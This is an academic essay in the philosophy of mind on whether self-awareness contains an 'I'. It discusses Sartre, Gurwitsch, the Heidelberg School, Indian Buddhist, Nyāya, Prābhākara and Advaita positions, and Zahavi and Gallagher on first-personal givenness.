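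The same difficulty affects the self-awareness Sartre wants to keep. He claims to remember consciousness of the book together with the non-positional awareness that this consciousness had of itself. But when most people remember reading, they remember the book. If memory can preserve an awareness that nobody attended to, an egological philosopher may report that she remembers herself there too. If it can't, Sartre's recollection supports neither the self-awareness he affirms nor the absence of the "I". His evidence is weak, though still a little better than a sleeper's blank memory of the night, because he remembers a good deal about the episode and the "I" is missing from it.

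A separate worry is that the runner may be dimly aware of himself after all, since the streetcar has to be overtaken *by him*, and a bystander wouldn't experience it that way. Sartre could answer that the experience depends on the runner without including any awareness of him. Similarly, people who say "it is raining" normally mean that it is raining where they are, but they needn't be thinking about where they are. This answer seems adequate, and it suggests how an experience could guide someone's actions without an "I".

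Besides the argument from memory, Sartre argues that consciousness is completely clear to itself. An "I" would have more to it than shows up at any one moment, so it would "slide into every consciousness like an opaque blade". Sarah Richmond, in her introduction to the 2004 translation of *The Transcendence of the Ego*, doubts that he learned this by describing experience. He assures readers that they know consciousness to be transparent and spontaneous but doesn't show how they know it. Even if he is right, the argument excludes only an ego that outlasts the experience or has more to it than the experience reveals, so there could still be a subject as thin as Strawson's.

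### How reflection produces an ego

Sartre still has to explain where the "I" comes from, and he uses hatred as an example. He sees Peter and feels a surge of repugnance, and he can't be wrong about feeling it. But when he thinks "I hate Peter", he claims far more, because hatred lasts. If he hates Peter, he hated him yesterday and goes on hating him while busy with something else. Sartre concludes that hatred is an object rather than an experience. It appears through many experiences, as an inkstand appears through many glimpses, and a person can be mistaken about it. Someone who shouts "I detest you" may take it back a moment later, explaining that he only said it in anger.

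For Sartre, the ego is a further object of the same kind. It is the unity of a person's hatreds, loves and actions, and it is nothing apart from them, as a melody is nothing apart from its notes. The repugnance comes first, but people suppose that the ego produces the hatred and the hatred produces the repugnance. Sartre therefore denies that the ego owns consciousness. In "my consciousness", the word "my" only picks out which consciousness is meant, as it picks out a day in "the day of my baptism". When Descartes looked at a chair, he could be certain only that "There is consciousness of this chair", which is very close to Lichtenberg's "it thinks".

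This account has an answer to Hume. Sartre says that the ego appears only out of the corner of the eye, while a person is attending to her feelings, and that it vanishes if she tries to look straight at it. If so, Hume was right that he couldn't observe a self, but he shouldn't have expected to.

But the ego Sartre describes is more like a person's picture of her own character and history than what she needs to think "I". Castañeda's soldier, who has forgotten his whole life, can still think "I am thirsty". Sartre comes close to noticing this when he admits that people say "I" without reflecting, that is, without attending to their own consciousness. A man hanging a picture may answer a question with "I am trying to hang this picture" while keeping his attention on the nail. According to Sartre, "I" here expresses an empty concept, and the speaker's body stands in for what is missing.

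Perry needed this concept in the supermarket, whether or not it is empty. When he thought "I am making a mess", he was attending to the sugar and not to his consciousness of it, yet he thought about himself as himself, and he stopped. Sartre explains how someone comes to picture himself as a man who hates Peter, but he doesn't explain the ability to think *de se*, which that picture depends on. Nobody can think "I hate Peter" unless he can already ascribe things to himself.

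### A field with no owner

Aron Gurwitsch, who named the egological and non-egological views, agreed with most of this. In *The awareness of embodied existence* (Gurwitsch, 2010), he describes an egological view as one on which people experience every act of consciousness as coming from the ego.

*A non-egological conception of consciousness* (Gurwitsch, 2010), an essay from 1941, sets out the position that Husserl held before he changed his mind. On this view, an act of consciousness is connected with the ego only when a thought of the ego comes up. Such a thought may come up at any time, and people may even be disposed to have it, but it becomes less likely the more absorbed someone is in an object.

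Gurwitsch's own contribution was to treat consciousness as a *field*. The woman's field contains the story, the pain in her foot and, at the margins, the chair and the room. The contents of a field depend on one another, unlike bricks in a heap, which stay the same when someone takes them out. The cramp interrupts the story, and each would be different without the other. The field organises itself, so it doesn't need an "I" to hold it together, and each experience's awareness of itself is part of that experience. This adds to Sartre's case by making it easier to see how experiences could be unified without anyone unifying them.

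Gurwitsch also said that reflection "creates nothing new" and only discovers what was already there. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an ego first appears in reflection. He followed Sartre in attributing the ego to a careless or "impure" kind of reflection, which turns a burst of anger into a lasting hatred. That may be right about hatred, but it is less convincing about "I am in pain", which isn't about the past or the future and seems to be true. If careful reflection can lead to that thought, its "I" must come from something other than a mistake.

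### Henrich's three components

Dieter Henrich tried to keep the anonymous field without deriving the "I" from it. He taught at Heidelberg, and philosophers call him and his students the Heidelberg School. He presented his model in a 1970 German essay, published in English a year later as *Self-consciousness, a critical introduction to a theory* (Henrich, 1971).

Henrich starts from the observation that nobody tries to become conscious in the way that people try to concentrate or observe something. Frank makes the same point by imagining an order. It makes sense to tell someone to pay attention, but only someone already conscious could understand the command "Be conscious!" Henrich infers that consciousness happens without anyone bringing it about. The same goes for its awareness of itself, which he calls *familiarity*. This familiarity is present before anyone reflects, and it is private,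 since each consciousness has an access to itself that no other has.

Henrich associates the "I", on the other hand, with activity. He thinks we can't understand how someone concentrates on an object, solves a problem, decides on a plan or waits anxiously for news unless there is an active principle that organises what goes on in the field. So his model has three components: the field, its familiarity with itself, and the active "I"-principle. He calls their connection "functional" and not "linear", meaning that they work together but none can be derived from another.

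Johann Gottlieb Fichte (1762–1814) had tried to derive everything in consciousness, including sensations, from the "I". Henrich admired Fichte and took from him the argument that nobody could recognise herself by reflection without already being acquainted with herself. But the woman did nothing to become aware of her cramp, and if familiarity has to be there before anyone does anything, it can't come from an "I" that is essentially active.

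Sartre went wrong in the opposite direction, by deriving the "I" from anonymous consciousness through reflection. Reflecting is something people do, and on Henrich's account it already requires the active principle, so it can't be what first produces the "I". Anonymous consciousness's familiarity with itself also doesn't amount to *de se* thought, which is thinking of someone *as oneself*. Sartre would reject the objection about activity, because he holds that reflection itself takes place without an "I". The objection about *de se* thought is harder for him to answer, and it concerns the same gap as the supermarket example.

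Henrich's alternative has a gap as well. He attributes both directing attention and thinking "I" to a single principle, and it isn't obvious that these go together. A cat stalking a bird concentrates on it and waits for the right moment to jump, but few people would conclude that the cat can think about itself as itself. If the active principle is only what the cat has, it doesn't explain "I"-thoughts, and if it includes the ability to think "I", Henrich has named that ability without explaining it.

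Zahavi (2007), in *The Heidelberg School and the Limits of Reflection*, lists the school's reasons for thinking that immediate self-awareness has no ego in it. Two of them are that the ego is active while this awareness isn't, and that to be aware of oneself as an ego would be to be aware of an object. Ulrich Pothast, a student of Henrich's, added that if an ego *has* the experience, it must be something other than the experience, so its awareness of the experience wouldn't be awareness of itself. As Zahavi points out, these reasons only work against an ego that is either a principle of activity or an owner separate from its experiences. Strawson would agree that the woman has no immediate awareness of anything like that. The subject he describes is ultimately identical with the experience, so Pothast's argument doesn't apply to it.

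### Frank's revision and Mach's mistake

In his 2022 revision of the model, Frank distinguishes two kinds of self-consciousness. *Anonymous* self-consciousness comes with sensations and feelings, and people express it best with exclamations such as "it hurts" or "how disgusting!" Frank denies that it is a relation, even between an experience and itself, because it involves no distinction between what is aware and what it is aware of. *Egological* self-consciousness, which requires concepts, is a person's awareness of herself as the subject of a conscious state.

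In Henrich's version, the two kinds of self-consciousness seemed to have little effect on each other. Frank holds that the egological kind rests on the anonymous kind. When the woman thinks "I should stand up", there is something it is like for her to think it, and she doesn't need another thought to make her conscious of it. The thought is conscious because it occurs in a field that is already aware of itself.

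This is a plausible account of why the thought is conscious, but it doesn't explain why the thought is about her *as herself*. The field would make the thought that the Danube is long conscious in the same way. And someone who is asleep still believes that she herself was born in a certain town, and that belief needs no field of consciousness. Frank only raises the question of whether the special unity of thinker and object in "I"-thoughts comes from the lack of distinction in anonymous awareness, though this is the part of his view that would matter most for whether "I"-thoughts depend on immediate self-awareness.

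Frank also uses the model to explain Mach's mistake on the omnibus. He holds that Mach's awareness of what he saw, which belonged to his own field of consciousness, was sound, and that only the "I"-principle failed.

But the "I"-principle didn't fail altogether. If another passenger had asked Mach what he was looking at, he could have said "I can see a shabby schoolmaster" and been right about who was seeing. His mistake was about who the man in the mirror was, so the case doesn't show that his seeing was anonymous. Avicenna could say that Mach was aware of himself throughout, as the one who was looking, and merely failed to recognise his reflection.

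### What makes an anonymous experience mine

If the woman did not experience the cramp as her own while she was reading, we need to explain why she later thinks "I was in pain" and not just "there was a pain". Zahavi complains that the Heidelberg School never explained how people can remember a past experience as their own.

What made the cramp hers is a different question from how she knows that it was hers. A non-egological philosopher can say that it was hers because it occurred in her stream of consciousness, or because it was a state of her body. Neither requires the experience to represent her, just as a letter can be in someone's handwriting without containing her name. She also doesn't obviously need a sign of ownership to know that the cramp was hers, if introspection gives her access only to her own pains. If she can also remember from the inside only experiences that she had, she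 can habitually go straight from "it hurts" to "I am in pain" without ever attributing another person's pain to herself.

A drawback of this explanation is that the woman would be right about whose pain it was because of how introspection and memory work, not because of what the pain was like. If somebody gave her a copy of another reader's memories, she would think "I was reading" just as naturally, and she would be wrong. Sartre accepts a similar consequence, since he allows that a person's ego might be made up entirely of false memories. Many critics will feel that this leaves something out, because the pain struck her as hers from the start. But non-egological philosophers deny that it did, so the critics need an independent reason to believe it.

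To form the habit, she must already be able to think "I." A creature with only an anonymous field of consciousness could have any number of pains without forming it. Henrich's model handles this better than Sartre's, because Henrich at least says that something besides the field is necessary.

### Why Henrich gave up the model

Henrich gave up the model. Zahavi reports that both Henrich and Frank came to doubt whether immediate self-awareness could be entirely without structure. They began to describe an anonymous dimension, an acquaintance with oneself and an organisation around an "I" as three moments of one phenomenon. We can distinguish these moments in thought, but they can't exist separately. Henrich concluded that nobody could explain how the three form a unity.

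This is a large change from the 1970 model, in which consciousness was originally anonymous and the "I" was one way of organising it. If the three moments can't exist apart, no creature has the anonymous kind of awareness alone. A dog with a hurt paw would either have a consciousness organised around an "I" or have no self-awareness at all. Henrich could still say that neither kind of awareness explains the other, but he could no longer say that the anonymous kind occurs without an "I".

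Henrich eventually returned to an egological view. Preyer calls the earlier and later Henrich "Henrich-1" and "Henrich-2", and describes the second as closer to Kant. Henrich-2 understands self-consciousness as a relation in which a subject knows itself. Preyer finds the beginnings of this view in Henrich's first essay on Fichte, from 1966, so the anonymous field looks more like a temporary departure than the starting point of his work. Frank reports that Henrich, in letters and conversations, dismissed the model of 1970 as "artificial" and too much like an ad hoc solution to a far more complex problem.

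The criticism is fair, because the model lists what a theory of self-consciousness has to include and treats the items as functionally connected, but doesn't explain what the connection consists in. Frank thinks Henrich should have repaired the model instead of going back to a knowing relation between the subject and itself. In such a relation, the subject has to recognise what it knows as itself, and Henrich had turned to the anonymous field because he couldn't see how reflection would make that possible.

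## Self-revealing awareness and the sense of "I" in Indian philosophy

Henrich eventually gave up the idea of a consciousness that is aware of itself without an "I". Buddhist philosophers in India defended a version of this idea for centuries. Some opponents denied that consciousness is aware of itself at all. Others agreed that it is, but thought it also reveals a self.

The debate often focused on simple perceptions, such as seeing something blue. Suppose a buyer at a market sees a blue pot and remembers it the next day. There is the pot, his seeing of it, and the buyer who sees. The schools disagreed about which of these his perception reveals to him at the time, and about where the thought "I see a blue pot" comes from. They called any single mental event, such as a perception, a memory or a thought, a *jñāna*, usually translated as "cognition".

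### Dignāga's argument from memory

Dignāga (c. 480–540), who founded the Buddhist tradition of logic and epistemology, held that every cognition is aware of itself. He called this *svasaṃvedana*, or "self-awareness", where "self" refers to the cognition and not to an owner. When the buyer sees the pot, a single event has two appearances, one of something blue and one of the seeing itself. The seeing is aware of itself, without using concepts, at the same moment as it presents the pot. Buddhists often compared this to a light, which makes other things visible and needs no second light to be seen.

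*Self-Awareness (svasaṃvedana) in Dignāga’s Pramāṇasamuccaya and -vṛtti* (Kellner, 2010) translates and analyses the passage in which Dignāga argues for this. Applied to the pot, the argument goes as follows.

1. The next day, the buyer remembers seeing the pot as well as the pot.
2. People remember only what they have experienced.
3. So he experienced his seeing as well as the pot.
4. Either the seeing was aware of itself, or he experienced it through another cognition.
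5. If he experienced it through another cognition, he can remember that one too, so he must have experienced it through a third, and so on without end.
6. So the seeing was aware of itself.

Kellner points out that this argument covers only cognitions that someone remembers or could remember. If the buyer also glanced at a dozen other pots and could never recall them, the argument doesn't apply to those glances. Dignāga doesn't say whether people can remember all their cognitions.

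The regress in the fifth step is also easier to stop than Dignāga suggests. It continues only if the buyer can remember each further cognition in the series, and it is hard to believe that he remembers an experience of an experience of an experience of seeing a pot. Dignāga might ask why some cognitions should be impossible to remember, but his opponents can answer that the series stops at a cognition nobody experienced, which by his own second step nobody can remember.

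Scholars disagree about what Dignāga meant by self-awareness, partly because his main work survives only in two divergent Tibetan translations and some Sanskrit fragments. Some think he meant that an act of seeing blue is aware of the blue appearance it contains. According to *Self-Awareness in Tibetan Buddhism* (Mascarello, 2025), Zhihua Yao concludes that Dignāga would have supported a higher-order thought theory. Kellner interprets self-awareness as a person's access to how things appear to them. Her reading fits Dignāga's regress argument better than Yao's, because the argument is meant to show that being aware of a cognition doesn't require a second cognition.

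According to *Recall the Memory Argument for Inner Awareness*, Uriah Kriegel and Anna Giustina have recently used the argument to support the principle that the subject of a conscious state is always aware of that state. This differs slightly from Dignāga's conclusion that the state is aware of itself.

### What Dharmakīrti adds

Dharmakīrti (c. 600–660), Dignāga's most influential successor, relied less on memory. He argued that the buyer couldn't see the pot at all unless he was aware of seeing it. For the pot to be something he perceives, a perception of it must exist as well as the pot itself, and unless he knows that the perception exists, he can't treat the pot as something he has perceived. If he needed a second perception to know the first, he would need a third to know the second, and so on without end, so he would never see the pot.

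This argument would cover every perception, including the forgotten glances. But as Mascarello reports, Kellner objects that it moves from the claim that the perception must *exist* to the claim that the buyer must *know* of it. The buyer's eyes also have to be working for him to see the pot, but he doesn't have to know that they are.

Dharmakīrti also wrote that "Blue and its cognition are not different because they are necessarily perceived together". Nobody experiences blue without being aware of it, or has an awareness with no content. Later writers often took this as proof that external objects don't exist, but Dharmakīrti seems to have thought the argument holds even if a pot outside the mind causes the blue appearance. The argument is unconvincing on either reading, because two things can always appear together and still be different. For example, nobody can see a pot's colour without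 seeing some shape, even though colour and shape are different properties.

Another of Dharmakīrti's remarks is relevant to Zahavi's complaint that the Heidelberg School never explained how people remember past experiences as their own. Dharmakīrti says that if the buyer could remember his act of seeing without having experienced it, he would know about it the way he knows about other people's cognitions. So the difference between his own past and somebody else's depends on which cognitions he experienced from the inside, not on an owner of those cognitions.

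### Why no self appears

Dignāga and Dharmakīrti both denied that self-awareness reveals a self. When someone sees a blue pot, only something blue and an apprehending of it appear, and Dignāga thought that even these two are not ultimately separate. Both philosophers held that no further thing does the apprehending. They also held that perception is free of concepts, so the thought "I see a blue pot", which uses the concept "I", is not a perception.

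Bhaṭṭa Rāmakaṇṭha, a tenth-century Kashmiri theologian from a tradition devoted to the god Śiva, accepted self-awareness and used it to argue against the Buddhists. Watson (2010) reconstructs the dispute in *Bhaṭṭa Rāmakaṇṭha’s Elaboration of Self-Awareness (svasaṃvedana)*. Rāmakaṇṭha says that a person may perceive a pot, then a cloth, then a pain, but the perceiver always seems to be the same. His Buddhist opponent agrees that it seems so, but says there is really a series of momentary perceivers, which follow one another so quickly and are so alike that people mistake them for one, just as a calm river can look like a single unmoving thing.

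Rāmakaṇṭha's position raises two problems for this answer. First, if nothing lasts for more than a moment, it is unclear how anyone acquired the idea of something lasting. Second, Dharmakīrti's followers held that a cognition can be wrong about its object but never about itself, so it is unclear how consciousness could mistake itself for something permanent. Claus Oetke has suggested in reply to the second problem that even if every cognition perceives itself correctly, not everything it thinks about itself has to be a perception. The first problem seems harder to answer.

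However, Rāmakaṇṭha's own evidence is weak. He says that consciousness never detects a break in its existence. But nobody could detect such a break while it lasted, so we would notice none even if breaks occurred.

Some modern interpreters think self-awareness involves more of a subject than the Buddhists admitted. Jonardon Ganeri finds a primitive sense of ownership in Dharmakīrti. Coseru (2024), in *Can There Be Something It Is Like to Be No One*, argues that an experience is always *for* someone, though an infant or an animal may have no sense of owning it. The Buddhists mainly denied an enduring self distinct from the stream of mental and physical events. Their denial is compatible with a subject that lasts only as long as an experience, like the one Strawson describes.

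### Remembering the pot without having been aware of seeing it

Other Buddhists rejected self-awareness altogether. Candrakīrti (c. 600–650) and Śāntideva (c. 650–750) belonged to the Madhyamaka school, which holds that nothing has a nature of its own independently of other things. Candrakīrti objected that self-awareness would make the agent, the action and its object identical. Śāntideva argued that awareness can't be aware of itself, just as a sword can't cut itself. Śāntarakṣita (725–788), who combined Madhyamaka with a belief in self-awareness, answered that self-awareness is simply what distinguishes a conscious thing from an unconscious one. On his view, it isn't an action that something performs on itself, so the comparison with a sword fails.

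They reply to the memory argument with Śāntideva's claim that "it's through the link with things experienced that memory occurs" (in the English translation published by Tsadra, a Tibetan Buddhist studies foundation). He compares this to a rat's poison. In the example, as commentators explain it, a rat bites a hibernating bear, which goes on sleeping. In spring the bear wakes up with a painful infection and realises that something bit it, though it wasn't aware of the bite at the time. In the same way, the buyer may have been aware only of the pot. The next day he remembers the pot, and by remembering it he comes to know that he saw it.

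Interpreters disagree about how someone who remembers blue knows that he saw it. Paul Williams thinks that he infers it from remembering blue. Daniel Cozort denies that this is merely an inference, because then it wouldn't be a memory of the earlier awareness. Jay Garfield takes the point to be that a person can have a thought about a past perception even if he wasn't aware of perceiving at the time.

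Thompson (2010), in *Self-No-Self?*, defends the memory argument, which he reads as an inference to the best explanation, against this reply. He objects that a bear working out that something bit it is inferring the bite rather than remembering it, much as someone might infer from the date on a letter when the sender posted it. When the buyer remembers the pot, it appears to him as something past. Thompson follows Husserl in explaining this by saying that the buyer relives his earlier seeing of the pot, though usually without paying attention to the seeing. If so, the seeing is already part of his memory of the pot, and he doesn't need to infer it.

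Thompson is right that remembering differs from drawing a conclusion about the past, but this doesn't show that the buyer was aware of his seeing when it happened. The second step of Dignāga's argument is true if it means that nobody can remember seeing a pot without having seen one. But the third step follows only if it means that nobody can remember seeing a pot without having been *aware* of seeing it, which Candrakīrti and Śāntideva deny. Memories also contain things that weren't in the original experience. People sometimes remember a scene from across the room, with themselves in it, though they never saw it from there.

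Candrakīrti states the argument he is attacking in terms of the memory "I saw". Thompson prefers a version without the "I", because otherwise someone could reply, as Sartre did about reading, that the "I" appears only when a person looks back on the experience. So even this stronger version supports at most an awareness of the seeing, not of the person who sees.

### Nyāya: a later cognition reveals the seeing

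The philosophers of the Nyāya school, who were realists about the external world, thought that the buyer's perception reveals only the pot. Slightly later, he may have a further cognition of the form "I see a blue pot" through the *manas*, an inner faculty of attention. They called this further cognition *anuvyavasāya*.

This gives Nyāya its own explanation of memory. The buyer can remember seeing the pot because he noticed that he was seeing it. Nyāya can also avoid Dignāga's regress, since the buyer may think "I see a blue pot" without being aware of that thought in turn. Al-Ghazālī stopped a similar series in the same way. But on this account, if the buyer never noticed that he was seeing the pot, he shouldn't be able to remember seeing it, and people often seem to remember perceptions that they didn't notice at the time. Nyāya philosophers would have to say that the noticing was too brief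 to stand out, or that in these cases people infer that they saw something, as Śāntideva's bear infers the bite.

Many Nyāya philosophers, from Uddyotakara in the sixth century onwards, held that a cognition with "I" in it is a perception of the self, a lasting substance that has cognitions as its qualities. They also argued for such a self from the way people connect their experiences. Someone who sees a pot in the morning and picks it up in the evening can think "I am touching the pot that I saw." They thought this was possible only if a single subject had both experiences.

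Buddhists answered that the morning's seeing leaves a trace, which each moment of consciousness passes on to the next until it produces the evening's thought. This seems enough to show that the argument isn't decisive, because a later event can carry information about an earlier one even if no single thing underwent both. The word "I" doesn't settle the matter either. Rāmakaṇṭha considers the objection that "I" might be like "forest", which sounds like the name of one thing but refers to many trees. The buyer can be right that *he* sees the pot, and immune to error about who sees it, without knowing whether he is a substance or a series of moments of consciousness.

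### Prābhākara: pot, seeing and seer together

The followers of Prabhākara, a philosopher of the Mīmāṃsā school of Vedic interpretation, agreed with Dignāga that cognitions reveal themselves. They added that each cognition also reveals the person who has it. When the buyer sees the pot, his seeing reveals the pot, itself and the buyer all at once.

Only the pot appears as an object, however. In Watson's translation, Prabhākara taught that "One is aware of consciousness as consciousness, not as an object of consciousness". The self likewise appears only as the one who perceives. The Prābhākaras considered this an advantage over Nyāya. They argued that the self can't perceive itself as an object, just as a fingertip can't touch itself, because nothing can be both the agent and the object of one action.

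The Prābhākaras' opponents pointed out that people often think "This is a pot" without thinking "I am looking at a pot." This shows that the concept "I" is sometimes absent, but the Prābhākaras could reply that these people are aware of themselves without using the concept. Rāmakaṇṭha, who held a similar view, compared this kind of awareness to a walker's awareness of the grass beside the path, which stays in his field of vision though he never looks at it.

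The comparison clarifies the view but doesn't support it against Dignāga, who could say that the only thing the buyer fails to attend to is his seeing. Deciding between the two positions requires knowing whether the seeing appears as *somebody's*. Avicenna and Barbieri had the same difficulty in showing that experience includes its subject.

### Advaita: the witness and the "I"-maker

Advaita Vedānta, the school of Śaṅkara (eighth century), separates awareness from the "I" more sharply than Nyāya or the Prābhākaras do. Advaitins say that consciousness is self-luminous, meaning that nothing else is needed to reveal it. As the *witness* (*sākṣin*), it illuminates whatever goes on in a person's mind but doesn't act or change. The mind is separate from consciousness and isn't conscious by itself. One of its functions is the *ahaṃkāra*, literally the "I-maker", which produces the sense of being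 a particular person who sees, wants and does things.

When the buyer looks at the pot, his mind takes on the form of the pot and the witness illuminates it. The witness illuminates his sense of "I" in the same way, so for an Advaitin the "I" in "I see a blue pot" has more in common with the pot than with the awareness of it. People fail to notice this because they confuse the "I" with awareness. They say "I am fat" or "I am blind", which describe a body, and "I am conscious", as if all of these were true of one thing. Śaṅkara compares the consciousness that the "I" seems to have to the reflection of a face in a mirror, and on his view people normally mistake this reflection for themselves.

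One argument for the distinction is that a person can be aware of the sense of "I", and whatever a person is aware of must be different from the awareness of it. Dignāga would reject this principle, because he thought that a cognition can be aware of itself. Advaitins make an exception only for consciousness, which is evident without being an object. The Prābhākaras believed that the "I" is evident in this way too, so Advaitins would need to show that it can't be.

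Advaitins also appeal to dreamless sleep. They say that the sense of "I" disappears then, but that people wake up and report "I slept well and knew nothing." Since people remember only what they have experienced, Advaitins conclude that some awareness must have been present. This is the same move as Dignāga's second step, and Nyāya philosophers gave a similar reply to it. They said that the sleeper infers that he knew nothing, for instance because he remembers nothing.

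Advaitins believe that there is ultimately only one consciousness, which is everyone's true self. The witness is therefore neither a momentary cognition, as it would be for Dignāga, nor a separate self for each person, as it would be for Nyāya. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Chakravarthi Ram-Prasad, reports that various Advaitins denied that there can be self-awareness without embodiment. This is consistent with a witness that needs no body if "self-awareness" means awareness of oneself as a particular individual. The Jain philosopher Prabhācandra, by contrast, argued in the eleventh century that one could be aware of oneself without being aware of a body, much as Avicenna did with his flying man.

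### Where the schools separate awareness from "I"

| School | The seeing | The seer | The "I" in "I see a blue pot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignāga and Dharmakīrti | Is aware of itself | Does not appear | A concept that people apply to a series of cognitions |
| Candrakīrti and Śāntideva | Is not aware of itself | Does not appear | An everyday way of speaking |
| Nyāya | Appears in a later cognition | Appears in a later cognition | Refers to a lasting self |
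| Prābhākara | Reveals itself | Appears at once, but only as subject | Refers to the knower who has already appeared |
| Advaita | The witness illuminates it | The witness is self-luminous but is no particular person | A product of the mind |

Nyāya doesn't recognise immediate self-awareness, so it doesn't separate it from self-attribution. In its view, the buyer becomes aware of his seeing and of himself by thinking "I see a blue pot." Candrakīrti and Śāntideva also reject immediate self-awareness, but they don't posit a self instead.

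Dignāga and Dharmakīrti, the Prābhākaras and the Advaitins all distinguish immediate self-awareness from the thought of oneself as "I", but for different reasons. Dignāga and Dharmakīrti, who are Buddhists, hold that immediate self-awareness is free of concepts and that there is no lasting self for "I" to refer to. The Prābhākaras hold that the self appears as subject in immediate awareness, whereas an "I"-thought of the kind their opponents describe would make it an object. The Advaitins attribute immediate self-awareness to consciousness and the "I"-thought to the mind.

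Rāmakaṇṭha gives the most detailed account of how self-awareness differs from the thought of "I". According to Watson, he thinks that self-awareness goes on all the time, even in deep sleep, and needs neither language nor attention. An "I"-thought needs both, comes a moment after the perception it is about, and occurs only now and then. Dharmakīrti could accept most of these contrasts, but he thinks that self-awareness reveals no self, while Rāmakaṇṭha thinks that it reveals a permanent self, which is simply consciousness. So someone can hold that self-awareness occurs without any thought of "I" whether or not they believe there is a self.

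Rāmakaṇṭha assigns "I"-thoughts to the intellect and the *ahaṃkāra*, so their coming and going doesn't show that the perceiver comes and goes. He admits that the concept "I" fits the self only roughly, but thinks it fits well enough for everyday communication. He holds that people can be sure "I" refers to one thing, rather than to many as "forest" does, because they are already aware of that one thing before they use the word. On this view, immediate self-awareness justifies using "I" but doesn't explain how people acquire the concept.

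## The view that every experience is given as mine

Like Rāmakaṇṭha, the contemporary Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi finds a self in consciousness, but he does not think it is permanent. He holds that each of a person's experiences appears to her in a way that it appears to nobody else, and that this first-personal way of appearing is already a minimal self. Shaun Gallagher, an American philosopher who often writes with Zahavi, holds a closely related view. Both use the word *givenness* for the way an experience appears to whoever has it.

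### An apple, a lemon and a memory

Zahavi (2011), in *The Experiential Self*, asks readers to imagine seeing a green apple, then seeing a yellow lemon, and finally remembering the lemon. The first experience is a perception of an apple and the last is a memory of a lemon, but Zahavi denies that they differ as radically as one person's experience differs from another's. He holds that both have the same first-personal givenness, which he interchangeably calls "for-me-ness" and "mineness".

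For-me-ness concerns *how* a person experiences things, not *what* she experiences, so it is not an ingredient of experience like the lemon's colour or sourness. It also has little in common with owning a car. When small children start saying "mine", they often mean "not yours", but a child's pain appears to her as it appears to nobody else before she has any idea that other people have pains.

Few people would dispute that every experience is had by someone, just as there is no horse-riding without a horse. That could be true without affecting what experiences are like. In *For-Me-Ness*, Zahavi and Kriegel make the further claim that for-me-ness does affect what they are like. They compare consciously seeing a yellow lemon with *blindsight*, in which people respond correctly to things in a part of their visual field where they have no conscious sight. The brain may represent the same colour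 and shape in both cases, but only in conscious sight does the lemon appear *to* someone. Zahavi and Kriegel can also agree with Hume that he never caught himself without a perception. For-me-ness never occurs on its own, so he couldn't have found it as one more item among his perceptions.

Zahavi identifies the minimal self with this givenness, so he thinks it is a mistake to ask what *has* the givenness. Philosophers have often thought of the self either as an owner that exists apart from its experiences or as a bundle of experiences, and Zahavi wants a position in between. He prefers the phrase "subjectivity of experience" to "subject of experience", because the second suggests something one might find apart from the experience.

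Zahavi's experiential self lasts longer than Strawson's subjects, each of which may vanish with its experience. Like Sartre, Zahavi relies on Husserl's account of time to explain how the stream of consciousness is unified without any unchanging thing behind it. Unlike Avicenna, he thinks there is no experiential self in dreamless sleep. But he doesn't think such gaps threaten the self's identity, because any experience that someone lives through first-personally is hers, whenever it occurs.

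One objection is that everyone's experiences have first-personal givenness, so it can't be what makes someone a particular self. Zahavi replies by imagining that he is one of two clones whose bodies and minds are exactly alike. An observer could tell them apart only by where they were. But Zahavi would not confuse himself with the other clone, because only one of the two streams of experience would appear to him from the inside.

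This shows that there would be two streams, but not what makes them two. The twin could say with equal truth that only *his* experiences appear to him. The same difficulty affects the apple and the lemon. The two experiences are linked to each other, and not to other people's, by being first-personal *for the same person*, but that could be true without her being aware of it.

### Gallagher on ownership

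Gallagher describes the same feature as a pre-reflective *sense of ownership*, and he applies it to the body as well as to experiences. Someone reaching for a hammer may have to look for it, but she doesn't have to look for her hand. Gallagher distinguishes the sense of ownership from the *sense of agency*, the sense of being the one who produces a movement or a thought. A pedestrian pushed from behind feels at once that she isn't causing her body to move, though it still feels like her body.

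Some critics object that there is no sense of ownership "over and above" a person's thoughts, perceptions and sensations. Gallagher and Zahavi reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that they never claimed there was. They treat ownership as an intrinsic feature of an experience, not a second experience that accompanies it, which they say makes their view as deflationary as the critics could want. The reply corrects a misunderstanding, but it makes the view harder to distinguish from its denial, and some critics say the view can't be tested.

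### From a headache to "I have a headache"

If Zahavi and Gallagher are right, the woman with the novel was already experiencing her cramp as her own before she put the book down, without having to work out whose it was. When she thinks "I am in pain", she puts that experience into words.

They borrow an example from Sartre's later work. A man is counting the cigarettes in a case, with his attention on the cigarettes. If someone asks what he is doing, he can answer at once, "I am counting". They think he can do this because he was aware of counting all along. Reflection does change the experience, since he now attends to something he wasn't attending to before, but what he reports must fit the experience he was already having. They regard pre-reflective awareness as necessary for such answers but not sufficient, since many animals have it but lack the concepts needed to answer.

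In *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood* (2018), Zahavi uses this view to argue against Lichtenberg's "it thinks". If experience were impersonal, he argues, someone who said "I have a headache" rather than "There is a headache" would be saying too much, and so falsifying her experience instead of articulating it.

"Falsifying" seems too strong. A woman who hears a knock and says "Someone is at my door" adds something she couldn't learn from the sound alone, that the door is hers, but what she says is true. In the same way, "I have a headache" could be true, and she could know it, even if nothing in the headache indicated whose it was. Zahavi's view is simpler here, because it finds a basis for the "I" in the experience itself, while his opponents have to find one elsewhere, for instance in the fact that people can introspect only their own headaches.

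### Why the two kinds of view might merge

The choice between an egological and a non-egological view matters if the subject is distinct from the experience. But if the self is the first-personal givenness of experience, then anyone aware of an experience in this first-personal way is already aware of herself. Zahavi concludes that, strictly speaking, no self-awareness is non-egological. The self is present, though in different ways, when someone is absorbed in a film, feels humiliated or reconsiders her goals in life.

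Zahavi finds support in Sartre. Sartre's early essay defended a non-egological view, but in *Being and Nothingness* he denied that pre-reflective consciousness is impersonal and said it has a "fundamental selfness". Zahavi takes him to be recommending that philosophers work out what a self is by studying self-consciousness, instead of starting with a fixed idea of a self and asking whether consciousness contains one.

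Philosophers sympathetic to Buddhism have replied that such a thin self is hardly a self. Miri Albahari defines a self as, among other things, an enduring owner of experiences that stands apart from them, and she argues that no such thing exists. But she believes in an unbroken *witness-consciousness*, which resembles the witness of Advaita Vedānta. Zahavi observes that this witness is in some ways more like a traditional self than anything he believes in, because it is distinct from experiences and doesn't depend on them. His own view, Albahari points out, is very close to the no-self views he criticises. Georges Dreyfus accepts that experiences are subjective and aware of themselves, but he calls it a distortion to turn this subjectivity into an enduring self.

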